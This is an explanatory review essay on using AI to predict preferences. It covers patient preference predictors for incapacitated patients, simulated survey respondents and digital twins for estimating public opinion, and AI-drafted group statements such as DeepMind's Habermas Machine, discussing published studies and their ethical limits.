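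None of these tests used a prediction to treat a real patient. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" towards increasingly personalised predictors, but none was in clinical use 18 years after the first proposal. One team planning a resuscitation tool for a university hospital explained on a BMJ blog that it was hard even to decide what the tool should predict. The tool could learn from past patients' resuscitation orders, but those orders may not match what the patients wanted. It could instead predict what the patient and doctor would have agreed after a discussion, but many patients have no record of one.

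Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part in decisions about them if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% would not. In interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 favoured using a predictor. But research cited in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* found that most patients also want their loved ones to make the decision. These findings support using a predictor to advise the family much more than using one to replace it.

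### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Critics of the PPP argue that accuracy is not enough. If S would have refused tube feeding, she would have had her own reasons, perhaps that she dreaded depending on others, and not that most women her age would refuse. The P4 is meant to answer this objection by drawing on what S herself wrote and did. Some critics reply that even a P4 relies on patterns across many people and can only produce a probability.

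Relatives also generalise, and a relative who guesses wrong also fails to respect the patient's wishes. But S's parents can ask her husband for his reasons and challenge them, while an 80% estimate comes with no comparable reasons to challenge. This is a serious problem if the estimate is used as the strong default. It is less serious if the estimate is used as a discussion aid, because the family can still look for reasons and may look harder if the estimate surprises them.

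Group data can also carry past injustice into the prediction. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on those orders could not distinguish patients who wanted CPR from patients who feared that doctors would give up on them too soon. Leaving ethnicity out would not solve the problem, because the model would predict the majority's preference for people who may not share it.

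Another objection is that even if a P4 predicted exactly what S would have written in an advance directive, she would not have decided anything. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would want. Writing one is an act, like giving consent, by which a person exercises the right to decide.

Earp and colleagues accept that explicit wishes should come first, and they see respect for autonomy as a matter of degree. A person could also consent in advance to the use of a P4. This would be a real choice, but it would resemble appointing a proxy, because S would have authorised a way of deciding without having agreed to or refused tube feeding.

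Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, worry that families and doctors would feel bound by the prediction. They imagine a woman on a ventilator whose children think dialysis would not help her, while an algorithm predicts that she would want it. American courts put substituted judgement ahead of best interests when they can, so the doctors might feel obliged to follow the algorithm. The children would then have to decide whether old Facebook posts outweigh the decline they have seen, and the P4 might add to their distress.

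Its defenders reply that its use would be voluntary and that the family would still decide. The Singapore study gives some reason to doubt that this protects patients enough. In 19 cases the recommendation contradicted the participant's own choice, and in 9 of those the participant came to accept it. Participants were deciding about their own lives and had just explained their reasons. A relative who is tired, upset and unsure what the patient wanted might be easier to sway. Some participants may have learned something from the model's reasoning, but an incapacitated patient cannot confirm that the reasoning is right.

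Old writings may also be a poor guide to what is good for the patient now. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues point out that many people who say they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury find, if it happens, that their life is better than they expected. A model that learned from what they wrote before the injury would repeat their mistake. Preferences about end-of-life treatment also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to predict.

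Earp and colleagues respond that this uncertainty affects every method. A directive can be out of date, and a surrogate may be relying on a conversation from ten years ago. They suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would compare predictions from earlier data with what these people say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. That would be a much better test than asking healthy people to imagine a coma. It would not settle whether S's earlier wishes should prevail if she were awake, had adapted to her condition and seemed content.

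### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 would fail no matter what data the patient left behind. If S's messages show what she would want, the P4 is unnecessary because her family should read the messages instead. If the messages do not show this, the P4 is unhelpful because it will fill the gap with patterns from the general population. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it does not address the argument directly, but it contains material for a reply.

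Marchegiani's most persuasive argument concerns explicit statements. Suppose S once texted a friend, "If I end up like that, pull the plug." Her family would want to know whether she was joking, what she had just seen and when she sent it. Fine-tuning discards most of that context and blends the message with everything else she wrote. Marchegiani instead proposes a "patient preference retriever". It would search a patient's records and messages for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date and source, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would decide what the statements meant.

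Unger (2026), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a six-month pilot at four hospitals in which a language model searched medical notes for records of conversations about patients' goals of care. It found about 15 notes a week that the hospitals' usual method would have missed, and reviewers judged more than 80% of the extra notes they checked to be of high quality. The pilot shows that some patients have already stated their wishes in places where doctors would not have found them, though it did not predict anyone's wishes.

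Retrieval works less well when the evidence is indirect. Suppose S had never mentioned tube feeding but had made 40 choices in one of the trade-off games on Earp and colleagues' list, consistently picking independence over a longer life. There would be no statement to retrieve, but her choices would clearly be relevant, and a model could combine them into an estimate, as the heart transplant researchers' models did with each participant's answers. So a predictor can be useful even when the patient left plenty of personal evidence. However, this example favours a small model whose weights the family can read, and gives little support for fine-tuning a language model on years of email.

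Marchegiani also assumes that people will interpret the retrieved statements well. Surrogates get about a third of predictions wrong, perhaps partly because they misread what they know. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates the patient's statements, others a prediction and others both, and comparing their accuracy. Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on competent people who can say what they would want, and the same method would work here.

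Earp and colleagues could reply that a population estimate is still worth having for patients who left no relevant evidence, since the rule that ignored every personal detail did as well as surrogates. Their proposal also allows for a P4 that starts from population surveys. Marchegiani would say that such a P4 is really a PPP. A family that hears an answer from a model of S, perhaps in her own style, may think that it came from her instead of treating it as a statistic.

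Recent evidence supports her worry. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) re-examined language models that researchers had built from detailed records of individual people. The models predicted people's answers 89.0% as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. Predicting the average answer to each question did better, at 92.6%. The questions were not about medical treatment, but the results show that a personalised model can score well without adding any information about the person.

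Developers could reduce the risk of misleading families by running the model twice, with and without the patient's data. If the prediction stayed the same, the family should hear that it was a population estimate. If it changed, the system could show relatives the passages that seemed to matter and let them judge. This design would combine Marchegiani's retriever with a prediction. She objects mainly to fine-tuning, but language models can also make predictions from passages included in the prompt, as in the study of interview transcripts that Earp and colleagues cite in their defence.

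### Best interests and children

In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grant, for the sake of argument, that impersonal data can never support substituted judgement, and propose using predictors for best-interests decisions instead. These decisions are common in intensive care, where doctors may know nothing about a patient who arrived unconscious and alone. Weissglass and colleagues argue that a predictor could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and that developers could settle technical questions with less controversy when predictors are used this way.

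Impersonal data fits this standard better, since one common way to judge a patient's best interests is to ask what a reasonable person would prefer in the same condition. But what people prefer can differ from what is in their interests. If most people want CPR because they overestimate how often it works, their answers are weak evidence that it would benefit a frail patient. A hospital would need to survey people who already knew the survival rates. The proposal has not been tested, and it is unclear how anyone would measure the accuracy of a best-interests decision.

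Children raise a further problem, because a young child has never had settled, competent preferences for a model to recover. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider a model that would predict a child's future preferences instead. Their main example is based on a British case from 2008. Hannah, who is 12, has heart failure and will probably die within months without a transplant. She understands this, refuses the operation and insists she will not change her mind. The real Hannah did change her mind, had the transplant and at 18 said she was glad.

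Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that such a prediction could not support substituted judgement in the adult sense, but could be one consideration in judging a child's best interests. They expect it to be most useful for children who can partly understand a decision but lack full capacity. If a model predicted that Hannah would very probably regret refusing, that would be a reason to press her to reconsider. Others argue that a well-informed young person has a right to be wrong, in which case future regret should not decide the matter.

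The decision also affects what the patient will later prefer. A girl who has the transplant may grow up to be grateful partly because she had it, and if she refuses and dies, she will have no later opinion to predict. Asking only whether she would be glad to have survived therefore favours treatment almost automatically. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise that predictions can reinforce or undermine themselves in this way. Somebody would also have to choose whether her views at 18, 30 or 60 should count. The idea is still only a proposal, and testing it properly could take years because researchers would have to wait for the children to grow up.

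### Helping people record their wishes

Funer and Hempeler think that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people state their wishes while they still can. This practice, called advance care planning, has had mixed results. Few people take part, discussions are often shallow, and the resulting documents can be hard to find when doctors need them. Digital tools could help with each of these problems. Northeastern University's *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* (2026) describes a tool that the university's researchers are developing to talk with seriously ill patients about their care. The four-hospital pilot shows how software can find the records afterwards.

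The Singapore study may be more useful as evidence for this approach than for prediction. One participant said that, unlike a multiple-choice form, the scenarios had shown her how "minute nuances" could change her decision. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference during the study. Such revisions would cause errors in a predictor, but a planning conversation is meant to prompt them, because it helps people work out what they want while they can still explain it to the relatives who may one day have to decide for them.

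Advance planning will not reach everyone. Few healthy 26-year-olds expect to need tube feeding, and no directive covers every condition. But planning can be combined with prediction. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft a directive for a healthy person to correct and approve. If the person read the draft carefully before approving it, the prediction would become their choice. Their corrections would also show how often the model had been wrong about them. Relatives would need to know this before relying on the model for a decision that the directive did not cover.

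## Predicting what the public thinks of a policy

A council planning a bus lane might want to know what share of residents support it, what share of shopkeepers do, or how a particular resident would vote. A model can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support the bus lane, and a model predicts 80 of the 100 answers correctly. If it mistakes 10 supporters for opponents and 10 opponents for supporters, it still estimates overall support correctly at 60%. If all 20 errors are supporters mistaken for opponents, it estimates support at 40%. Even in the first case, the 10 supporters it mistook for opponents could all be shopkeepers, and the council would then badly underestimate support among shopkeepers.

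Researchers make these predictions in two main ways. One is a silicon sample, in which they give a language model a profile, such as a 40-year-old liberal woman who left education after high school, and tell it to answer a survey question as that person. They repeat this for thousands of profiles and count the answers, either overall or within a group. The profiles often come from a real survey, so the mix of people is realistic, but the model generates the answers. The other is a digital twin, a model of one particular person that uses their earlier answers to predict the next one. Researchers combine many twins' predictions to estimate the views of a group or a whole population. The two methods differ in much the same way as the patient preference predictor and its personalised version.

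### What officials could do with a prediction

In *AI preference prediction and policy making*, Lim and Savulescu (2026) argue that AI predictions of public preferences could help officials, who often misjudge what their constituents want and rarely have the resources to ask them. Officials could use the predictions to screen a draft policy for likely objections, check their own beliefs about how acceptable it is, and help justify a proposal.

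Lim and Savulescu distinguish between using AI as an epistemic tool and using it as part of a procedure. If a council saw a prediction that most shopkeepers would oppose the bus lane and went to ask them why, it would be using the prediction as evidence. If it built the bus lane because residents' digital twins had voted for it, the prediction would be part of the procedure. This is close to the distinction between advisory and deciding use.

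They also distinguish predicting what groups think from predicting what individuals think, and predicting preferences from inferring values. A resident might oppose the bus lane but care a lot about clean air. Predicting her preference would capture only her opposition, while inferring her values might help the council find a scheme she would like better. But inferences about values are harder to check, because it is easier to find out from a survey whether she opposes the bus lane than why.

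The uses that Lim and Savulescu propose need different levels of accuracy. Screening can tolerate many mistakes, since officials lose only a little time on an objection that nobody holds, and they can judge any objection on its merits. A prediction used to check an official's beliefs only has to be closer to the truth than the official's own guess. Justifying a policy is much more demanding, because an official who cites public support is making a claim about what people think, and those people could fairly object that they were never consulted.

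Lim and Savulescu think the worries about AI in policymaking are legitimate, but that officials can avoid or reduce them by using predictions as the two propose. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should have no part in formal democratic decisions. They see a better use for them in informal public debate, where people look for information and hold their leaders to account.

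### One citizen's answer

In an election, citizens choose between bundles of policies, but someone who votes for a left-wing candidate may prefer some of the right-wing candidate's proposals. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, researchers ran an online experiment that asked volunteers to choose between random pairs of individual proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 67 proposals form 2,211 possible pairs, far more than anyone would answer, so Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether language models could predict the missing answers in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*.

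Researchers fine-tuned six models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on some of the participants' answers and tested them on the rest. The models were more accurate than a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing participants always choose Bolsonaro's. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis that includes the study, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) takes this as a sign that the models picked up preferences that cut across party lines.

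That may be right, but the bundle rule is a weak baseline. It cannot choose between two proposals from the same programme, and it does not account for proposals that are popular on both sides. A model could beat it by learning which proposals most people like, without learning anything about the individual.

The experiment's other result is more useful to a government. The researchers took a random sample of the participants, used a model to fill in answers that the sample had not given, and estimated all the participants' preferences more accurately than they could from the sample alone. They tested this only on the volunteers, not on Brazilians in general, and much better models have since replaced all six. The study is an early sign that the design can work, but it is a poor guide to how well it would work today.

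*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used stronger baselines. Its data came from a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The researchers gave language models a person's background and answers to 28 questions, and asked the models to predict the same person's answers to 14 others.

| Method | Information about each person | Correct answers |
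|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression | Five background facts | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | Background and 28 answers | 52.1% |
| Random forest | Background and 28 answers | 58.3% |

The regression and the random forest, which combines many decision trees, also learned from about 960 other people's answers to the questions they had to predict. Ku and colleagues point out that, without this training, the best language model was about 90% as accurate as the random forest. But always giving the most common answer was already 80% as accurate as the forest, and the researchers had told the language models how the population as a whole answered each question. Knowing 33 things about each person raised accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points over the most common answer. The background facts alone added almost nothing, which is discouraging for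 silicon samples that use little else.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the topic. On average, the language models correctly predicted which party a person thought would best improve welfare 67% of the time. They did worst on the central dispute in Taiwanese politics, correctly predicting where a person stood between independence and unification with China only 23% of the time. That question had an 11-point scale, which makes an exact match harder, yet the random forest got 56% right. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes language models hedge on such a sensitive subject, but two of the three models spread their answers more widely than real people did, which does not look much like hedging.

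### Errors that collect in one group

Officials often need to know about groups more than individuals, for example whether a policy has support among people without a degree. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) of the University of Leeds tested whether language models represent different groups of voters equally well. They used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, on 10,912 people who reported voting for one of the two main candidates in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 presidential election.

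Each person's profile gave their race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B how each person would vote. They then compared the predictions with the reported votes, group by group:

group error = | predicted Democratic share − reported Democratic share |

If 50% of a group voted for the Democrat and the model predicted 40%, the error would be 10 percentage points. Wrong predictions that cancel out within the group do not add to this error.

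For the 2020 election, Claude predicted 84.8% of individual votes correctly and Llama 85.8%. Their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. But Claude underestimated the Democratic share by 10.6 points among men and by 10.8 points among people with no more than a high school education. It also underestimated the share in both groups in 2012 and 2016, and Llama did so in all three elections. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters in 2020 by about 14 points, although that group had only 89 people.

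Claude's errors for men and women came from exaggerating a real difference between them. When the profile gave only a person's gender, Claude assigned every woman to Joe Biden and every man to Donald Trump in all 20 repetitions. This 100-point gap was 18 times the real one, which implies a real gap of about 5.5 points. With the full profile, Claude's gap was still about 20 points, 3.6 times the real one. A campaign that relied on these predictions would have greatly overestimated how divided men and women were.

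Qi and colleagues then removed one fact at a time from the 2020 profiles. Each row of the table shows the errors, in percentage points, for groups defined by the removed fact, such as men and women in the first row.

| Removed | Claude, largest error | Claude, mean error | Llama, largest error | Llama, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
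| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 |

Removing gender cut the largest error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama. Removing education cut Claude's largest error by 64% but made no significant difference to Llama's. Removing race increased the mean error by more than 40% for both models. None of these removals significantly reduced the accuracy of individual predictions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed their effects on error.

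Race carries information about voting that the rest of the profile lacks. When race was hidden, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. Gender carries much less information, and the models gave it far too much weight. A general policy of hiding sensitive characteristics would therefore help some groups and harm others. The researchers could tell which facts to hide only because they had the real votes. An official predicting reactions to a new policy would have no real answers to check the predictions against.

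Asking the model several times did not help either. Repetition removes random errors but not errors that a model makes every time, and Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of people, while Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Taking the majority of the runs can even create an error. Suppose 60% of a group votes Democratic, and the model picks the Democrat in 60% of its runs for each member. A majority vote over many runs would then predict that the whole group votes Democratic, an error of 40 points. Averaging the runs avoids this problem in theory, but in the study it changed group errors by at most 1.5 points because the runs agreed so often.

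The researchers also told the models not to understate how strongly people of the voter's own race or ethnicity favour a candidate. Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 then rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points, probably because the instruction implies that a community shares a preference and so encouraged the model to rely on a stereotype. A gentler version, which told the model to consider the community separately from the individual, did less harm but did not reliably help. It reduced some of Llama's errors in 2012 and 2016 by shifting predictions for every group towards the Democrats, which corrected an overall Republican lean but not the differences between groups. When Qi and colleagues altered Llama's internal activity directly, nearly every vote that changed moved towards the Democrat, and the overall error rose from 1.4 to 6.6 points.

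The three presidential elections are a fairly easy test because they took place before developers trained these models, and every profile included the voter's ideology, which strongly predicts their vote. Opinions on particular policies follow party lines less closely.

### Policy opinions and national averages

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested language models on 30 policy questions, on subjects such as abortion, guns and health care, from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. The models answered each question in the role of each respondent. The most accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of individual answers. Based on the published figures, always predicting the majority answer would have matched about 57%.

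Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, estimated national support for policies much more accurately than support within each party. Its national estimates were typically within 7 points of the survey result, though the worst was 27 points off, and it put the majority on the wrong side for 4 of the 30 policies. Its typical error was 20 points for Democrats and 33 points for Republicans. The national estimates were more accurate only because errors about the two parties often cancelled out. Shor and colleagues found that language models rely heavily on party stereotypes, which would produce errors in opposite directions.

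They also shuffled the order of the facts in each profile, without changing the wording, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, the same questions 100 times. Its estimates of support varied by 6 to 20 points, depending on the policy. Newer models may be steadier, but anyone who uses a silicon sample should run this test, since it is cheap and needs no human respondents.

Simpler methods can predict a national average better than language models, even though it is the easiest of the three targets. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with the European Social Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries. The simulated answers carried almost no information about individuals. They did better on differences between countries, but averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries came closer to each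 country's true figure. A government that wants a rough idea of opinion on a familiar subject may therefore get a better one from its neighbours' surveys. If nobody has surveyed opinion on a policy, the government can neither use this method nor directly check the language model's estimate.

### A poll with no respondents

Simulated opinions have already entered policy debate. In March 2026, the news site Axios interviewed Olivia Walton, who founded a maternal health centre at the Arkansas think tank Heartland Forward. The article, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), reported new findings that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Aaru, a company that simulates survey respondents, had produced the findings without questioning any members of the public. Weatherby and Recht point out in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that the original article did not mention that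 the respondents were simulated. Axios later added an editor's note saying it had updated the story to identify Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm".

Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) discloses near the end that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals using real demographic and behavioural data. The disclosure is easy to miss because the rest of the report describes the results as the views of "Americans" or "respondents". For example, it reports that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem and that 78.8% support more federal funding to reduce it. It also states that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to factors like bias. That claim is hard to reconcile with the errors in the academic tests.

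In its press release, the think tank Heartland Forward (2026) called these numbers "A Clear National Mandate" for more federal funding, paid maternity leave and longer coverage after birth under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Arkansas was the only state that had not extended coverage after birth to a year. Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) reported that a state legislator was interested in bringing back a bill to do so in 2027. The article repeated the 88% figure without saying that it came from a simulation.

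Some of the figures were about people's experiences rather than their opinions. The press release said that nearly 60% of Americans "report" direct or second-hand experience of complications in pregnancy or childbirth, and the poll summary put the figure for rural respondents at 67.7%. Finding out how common such experiences are requires medical records or answers from real people, even if a model might make a reasonable guess at what a rural voter thinks about Medicaid.

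In July the same campaign published a poll of 1,001 registered voters. According to Axios' *Poll* (2026), 77% said maternal health in America needed to improve, and 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. This suggests that the simulation was right about the general mood. The poll does not confirm the 88% figure, because its questions were different and it covered only registered voters.

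The July poll also measured how voters' opinions changed when they were given new information, which the simulated figures did not. After voters heard some facts about maternal deaths, the share who said that maternal health needed to improve rose 9 points to 86%. Among Republican women it rose 21 points. A single estimate of support, whether simulated or real, can miss how much an opinion depends on what people happen to know, which matters to an official who wants their considered judgement.

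### Whether a simulated opinion counts as an opinion

50+1 (2026), a website that averages opinion polls, responded to the Aaru episode by refusing to include simulated polls. It mainly objects that a poll measures opinion by asking people, while a simulation predicts what they would say. On this view, even a perfectly accurate prediction would not be a poll, because a poll is one of the ways citizens speak to those who govern them.

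Defenders of simulation can reply that ordinary polls also predict the views of people who never answered. Response rates have fallen sharply, and some groups respond less than others. Suppose rural residents are 20% of the population but only 10% of a poll's respondents. A pollster would usually give each rural answer a weight of 2 and every other answer a weight of about 0.89, so that the sample matches the population. The weighting works only if the rural residents who answered have similar views to those who did not.

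Many pollsters use multilevel regression and poststratification, which Shor and colleagues describe as the state of the art for estimating opinion in small groups. The pollster models how answers vary with characteristics such as age, education and place, then applies the model to the known make-up of the population. The published figure for a small town may therefore come mostly from the answers of similar people elsewhere.

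The reply shows that modelling alone does not disqualify an estimate. But an ordinary poll fits its model to new answers to the question it reports on. If a scandal turns people against a policy, their answers change and so does the estimate. A pure silicon sample uses no new answers, so it could miss the change unless its designers added recent information.

Simulating 50,000 people instead of 1,000 adds no information about the public, as 50+1 points out, because all the answers come from the same model. If that model is 7 points off on a policy, it will be about 7 points off at any sample size. In a random poll, going from 1,000 people to 50,000 would cut the margin of error from about 3 points to about 0.4. 50+1 also warns of a feedback loop in which pollsters use simulations and simulations are trained on the resulting polls.

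Designs that combine real answers with simulated ones fall between these cases. Shor and colleagues think that researchers may do better with such hybrids than by replacing surveys, and the Brazilian experiment gives some early support for this. The website 50+1 excludes hybrids too, which is sensible because its statistical methods rely on different polls making partly independent errors. A council has less reason to be so strict. It could ask a few hundred residents about the bus lane, use a model to estimate what the others think, and hold back some of the real answers to test the estimates for each group it cares about. It should also publish the number of people who actually answered the question, which was zero for the March maternal health figures.

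Even a well-tested estimate has limited authority when the council has to decide. Pereira and Xing argue in *AI use needs a cautionary pause* that officials should treat simulated results as a starting point and not as public opinion itself. This advice suits uses where officials go on to consult people, such as looking for objections. A vote is different because voters help make the decision as well as reveal what they want, much as a patient who writes an advance directive exercises a right to decide. If residents are entitled to vote on the bus lane, the council cannot skip the vote just because a confident prediction puts support at 60%.

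## Collective statements written and ranked by AI

A prediction that 60% of residents support a bus lane applies only to the lane the council has proposed. Some opponents might accept a lane that let vans unload before ten in the morning, but a poll will miss this unless somebody thinks to ask. Preference models can also be used with views that residents write in their own words. A language model drafts statements that the group might agree on, and a preference model estimates how strongly each resident would endorse each draft. Unlike simulated citizens, these residents have written about the question themselves, and they can read the result and reject it.

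### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the best-tested system of this kind, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on groups of about five people in the UK. Each group spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

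1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A preference model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best few drafts.
5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
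6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The language model drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and steps 3 to 5 happen again.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to virtual democracy applied to the wording of statements, except that people also vote after the simulated election. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

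A language model tends to write the same thing several times, so the voting rule has to handle near-identical drafts. If three of five people like a cautious yes, which appears in three nearly identical versions, and the other two want a plain no, a vote for a single favorite could go wrong. The three supporters might each choose a different version, and the plain no would win with two votes to one for each version. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, discards the weakest majorities. Each cautious yes beats the plain no by three to two, so one of them wins however many versions there are. The Borda count in the hospital ward example had no such protection against near-identical options.

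Mistakes at step 3 are harder to notice than mistakes in the final text. If the preference model predicts one participant's preferences wrongly, it may eliminate the draft that person would have liked best before anyone sees it. The 2026 paper warns that such errors could mostly affect people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. It suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

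### What the UK experiments found

In all, 5,734 people took part. The table shows the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's statement or a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | 56% of choices favoured the AI's |
| Revised statement or original | 1,692 in 349 groups | 64–68% favoured the revised one |
| Agreement before and after AI mediation | The same 1,692 | Up 6 to 9 points |
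| Agreement before and after reading each other's opinions | 372 in 75 groups | No change |

The human mediators were randomly chosen participants, not professionals. The researchers trained them and promised a bonus for each winning statement, but gave them no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The AI's 56 to 44 win over amateurs is modest. Its speed advantage probably matters more, because it took seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

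Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20, so one person changing sides adds 40 points. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one person changing sides in one in five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

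The last row of the table shows that people who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge, which suggests that the mediated statement caused the change. Neither group held a discussion, so the experiment does not show whether a machine does better than five people talking. The AI may not be essential, because opinions also converged in the rounds that a human mediator won.

To check whether the AI's statements neglected minority opinions, the researchers converted each text into a position on a line from disagreement to agreement. They worked out what mix of majority and minority opinions would match the position of the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average and had a weight of 29% in the original statements. After the critiques their weight rose to 36%, presumably because people in the minority had more to object to. This is better than the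 ordinary averages discussed earlier, which can leave a minority with no influence. But a statement can have the right position on the line and still leave out the minority's reasons. Independent raters saw no difference between the AI's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view. Participants' own positions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

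The closest thing to a real policy process was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation recruited 200 people representative of the UK population, who met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for trying to reduce the prison population, from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

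Better arguments or a slant in the model could explain why groups that never met moved in the same direction on some questions. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the direction its members moved. Their test measured only each statement's position, so it could have missed a difference in how skilfully the model's statements presented each side's case. The assembly also skipped the stage at which experts give evidence. Participants weighed reasons and could revise their views, but nobody made sure they knew the facts, so their final answers fall somewhat short of considered judgements.

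### A slate of statements with a guarantee

A single statement suits a group that has to act on one text, but an official who wants to know the range of opinion needs several. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a method that produces a slate of statements and proved that, under ideal conditions, the slate represents people in proportion to their numbers.

The method puts two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query asks how well a statement captures one person's view:

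DISC(i, α) = uᵢ(α)

Here uᵢ(α) is the rating that person i would give statement α. A generative query asks for a new statement that suits part of a group:

GEN(S, r) = the statement α with the largest possible r-th highest rating among the people in S

If S has 100 members and r is 100, the query returns the statement whose lowest rating from any member is as high as possible, and that statement is likely to be vague. If r is 1, the statement may appeal to only one person. For 100 people and a slate of five, the method sets r to 20. It generates the statement that 20 people can rate most highly, adds it to the slate, sets aside the 20 who like it best, and repeats with the remaining 80.

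The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people, k the number of statements on the slate, and ω(i) the statement assigned to person i, with each statement assigned to n/k people (rounded up or down where necessary). The slate satisfies the condition if people can be assigned to statements so that no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all three of these requirements:

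- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

If any 20 of the 100 people would all rate a statement "excellent", whether or not it is on the slate, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate no lower. The same holds for every other rating level.

To prove this, suppose there were such a group of 20, and consider the first member the method set aside. All 20 were still waiting at that point, so the method could have generated the statement they wanted, which all 20 would have rated at least θ. The method always picks the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, so everyone it set aside at that step rated the chosen statement at least θ. That includes the group's first member, who therefore has no complaint.

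The condition is met if just one of the 20 members is satisfied, so the other 19 could still be badly represented. Fish and colleagues show that a stronger condition, which would rule out any statement that all 20 preferred to their own, is sometimes impossible to meet. Views held by fewer than 20 people get no protection unless the slate is longer.

The proof also assumes that the language model answers both queries perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87% of the time. It was poor at working out which people could agree with one another, so the researchers used a standard clustering method for that and had the model write the statements.

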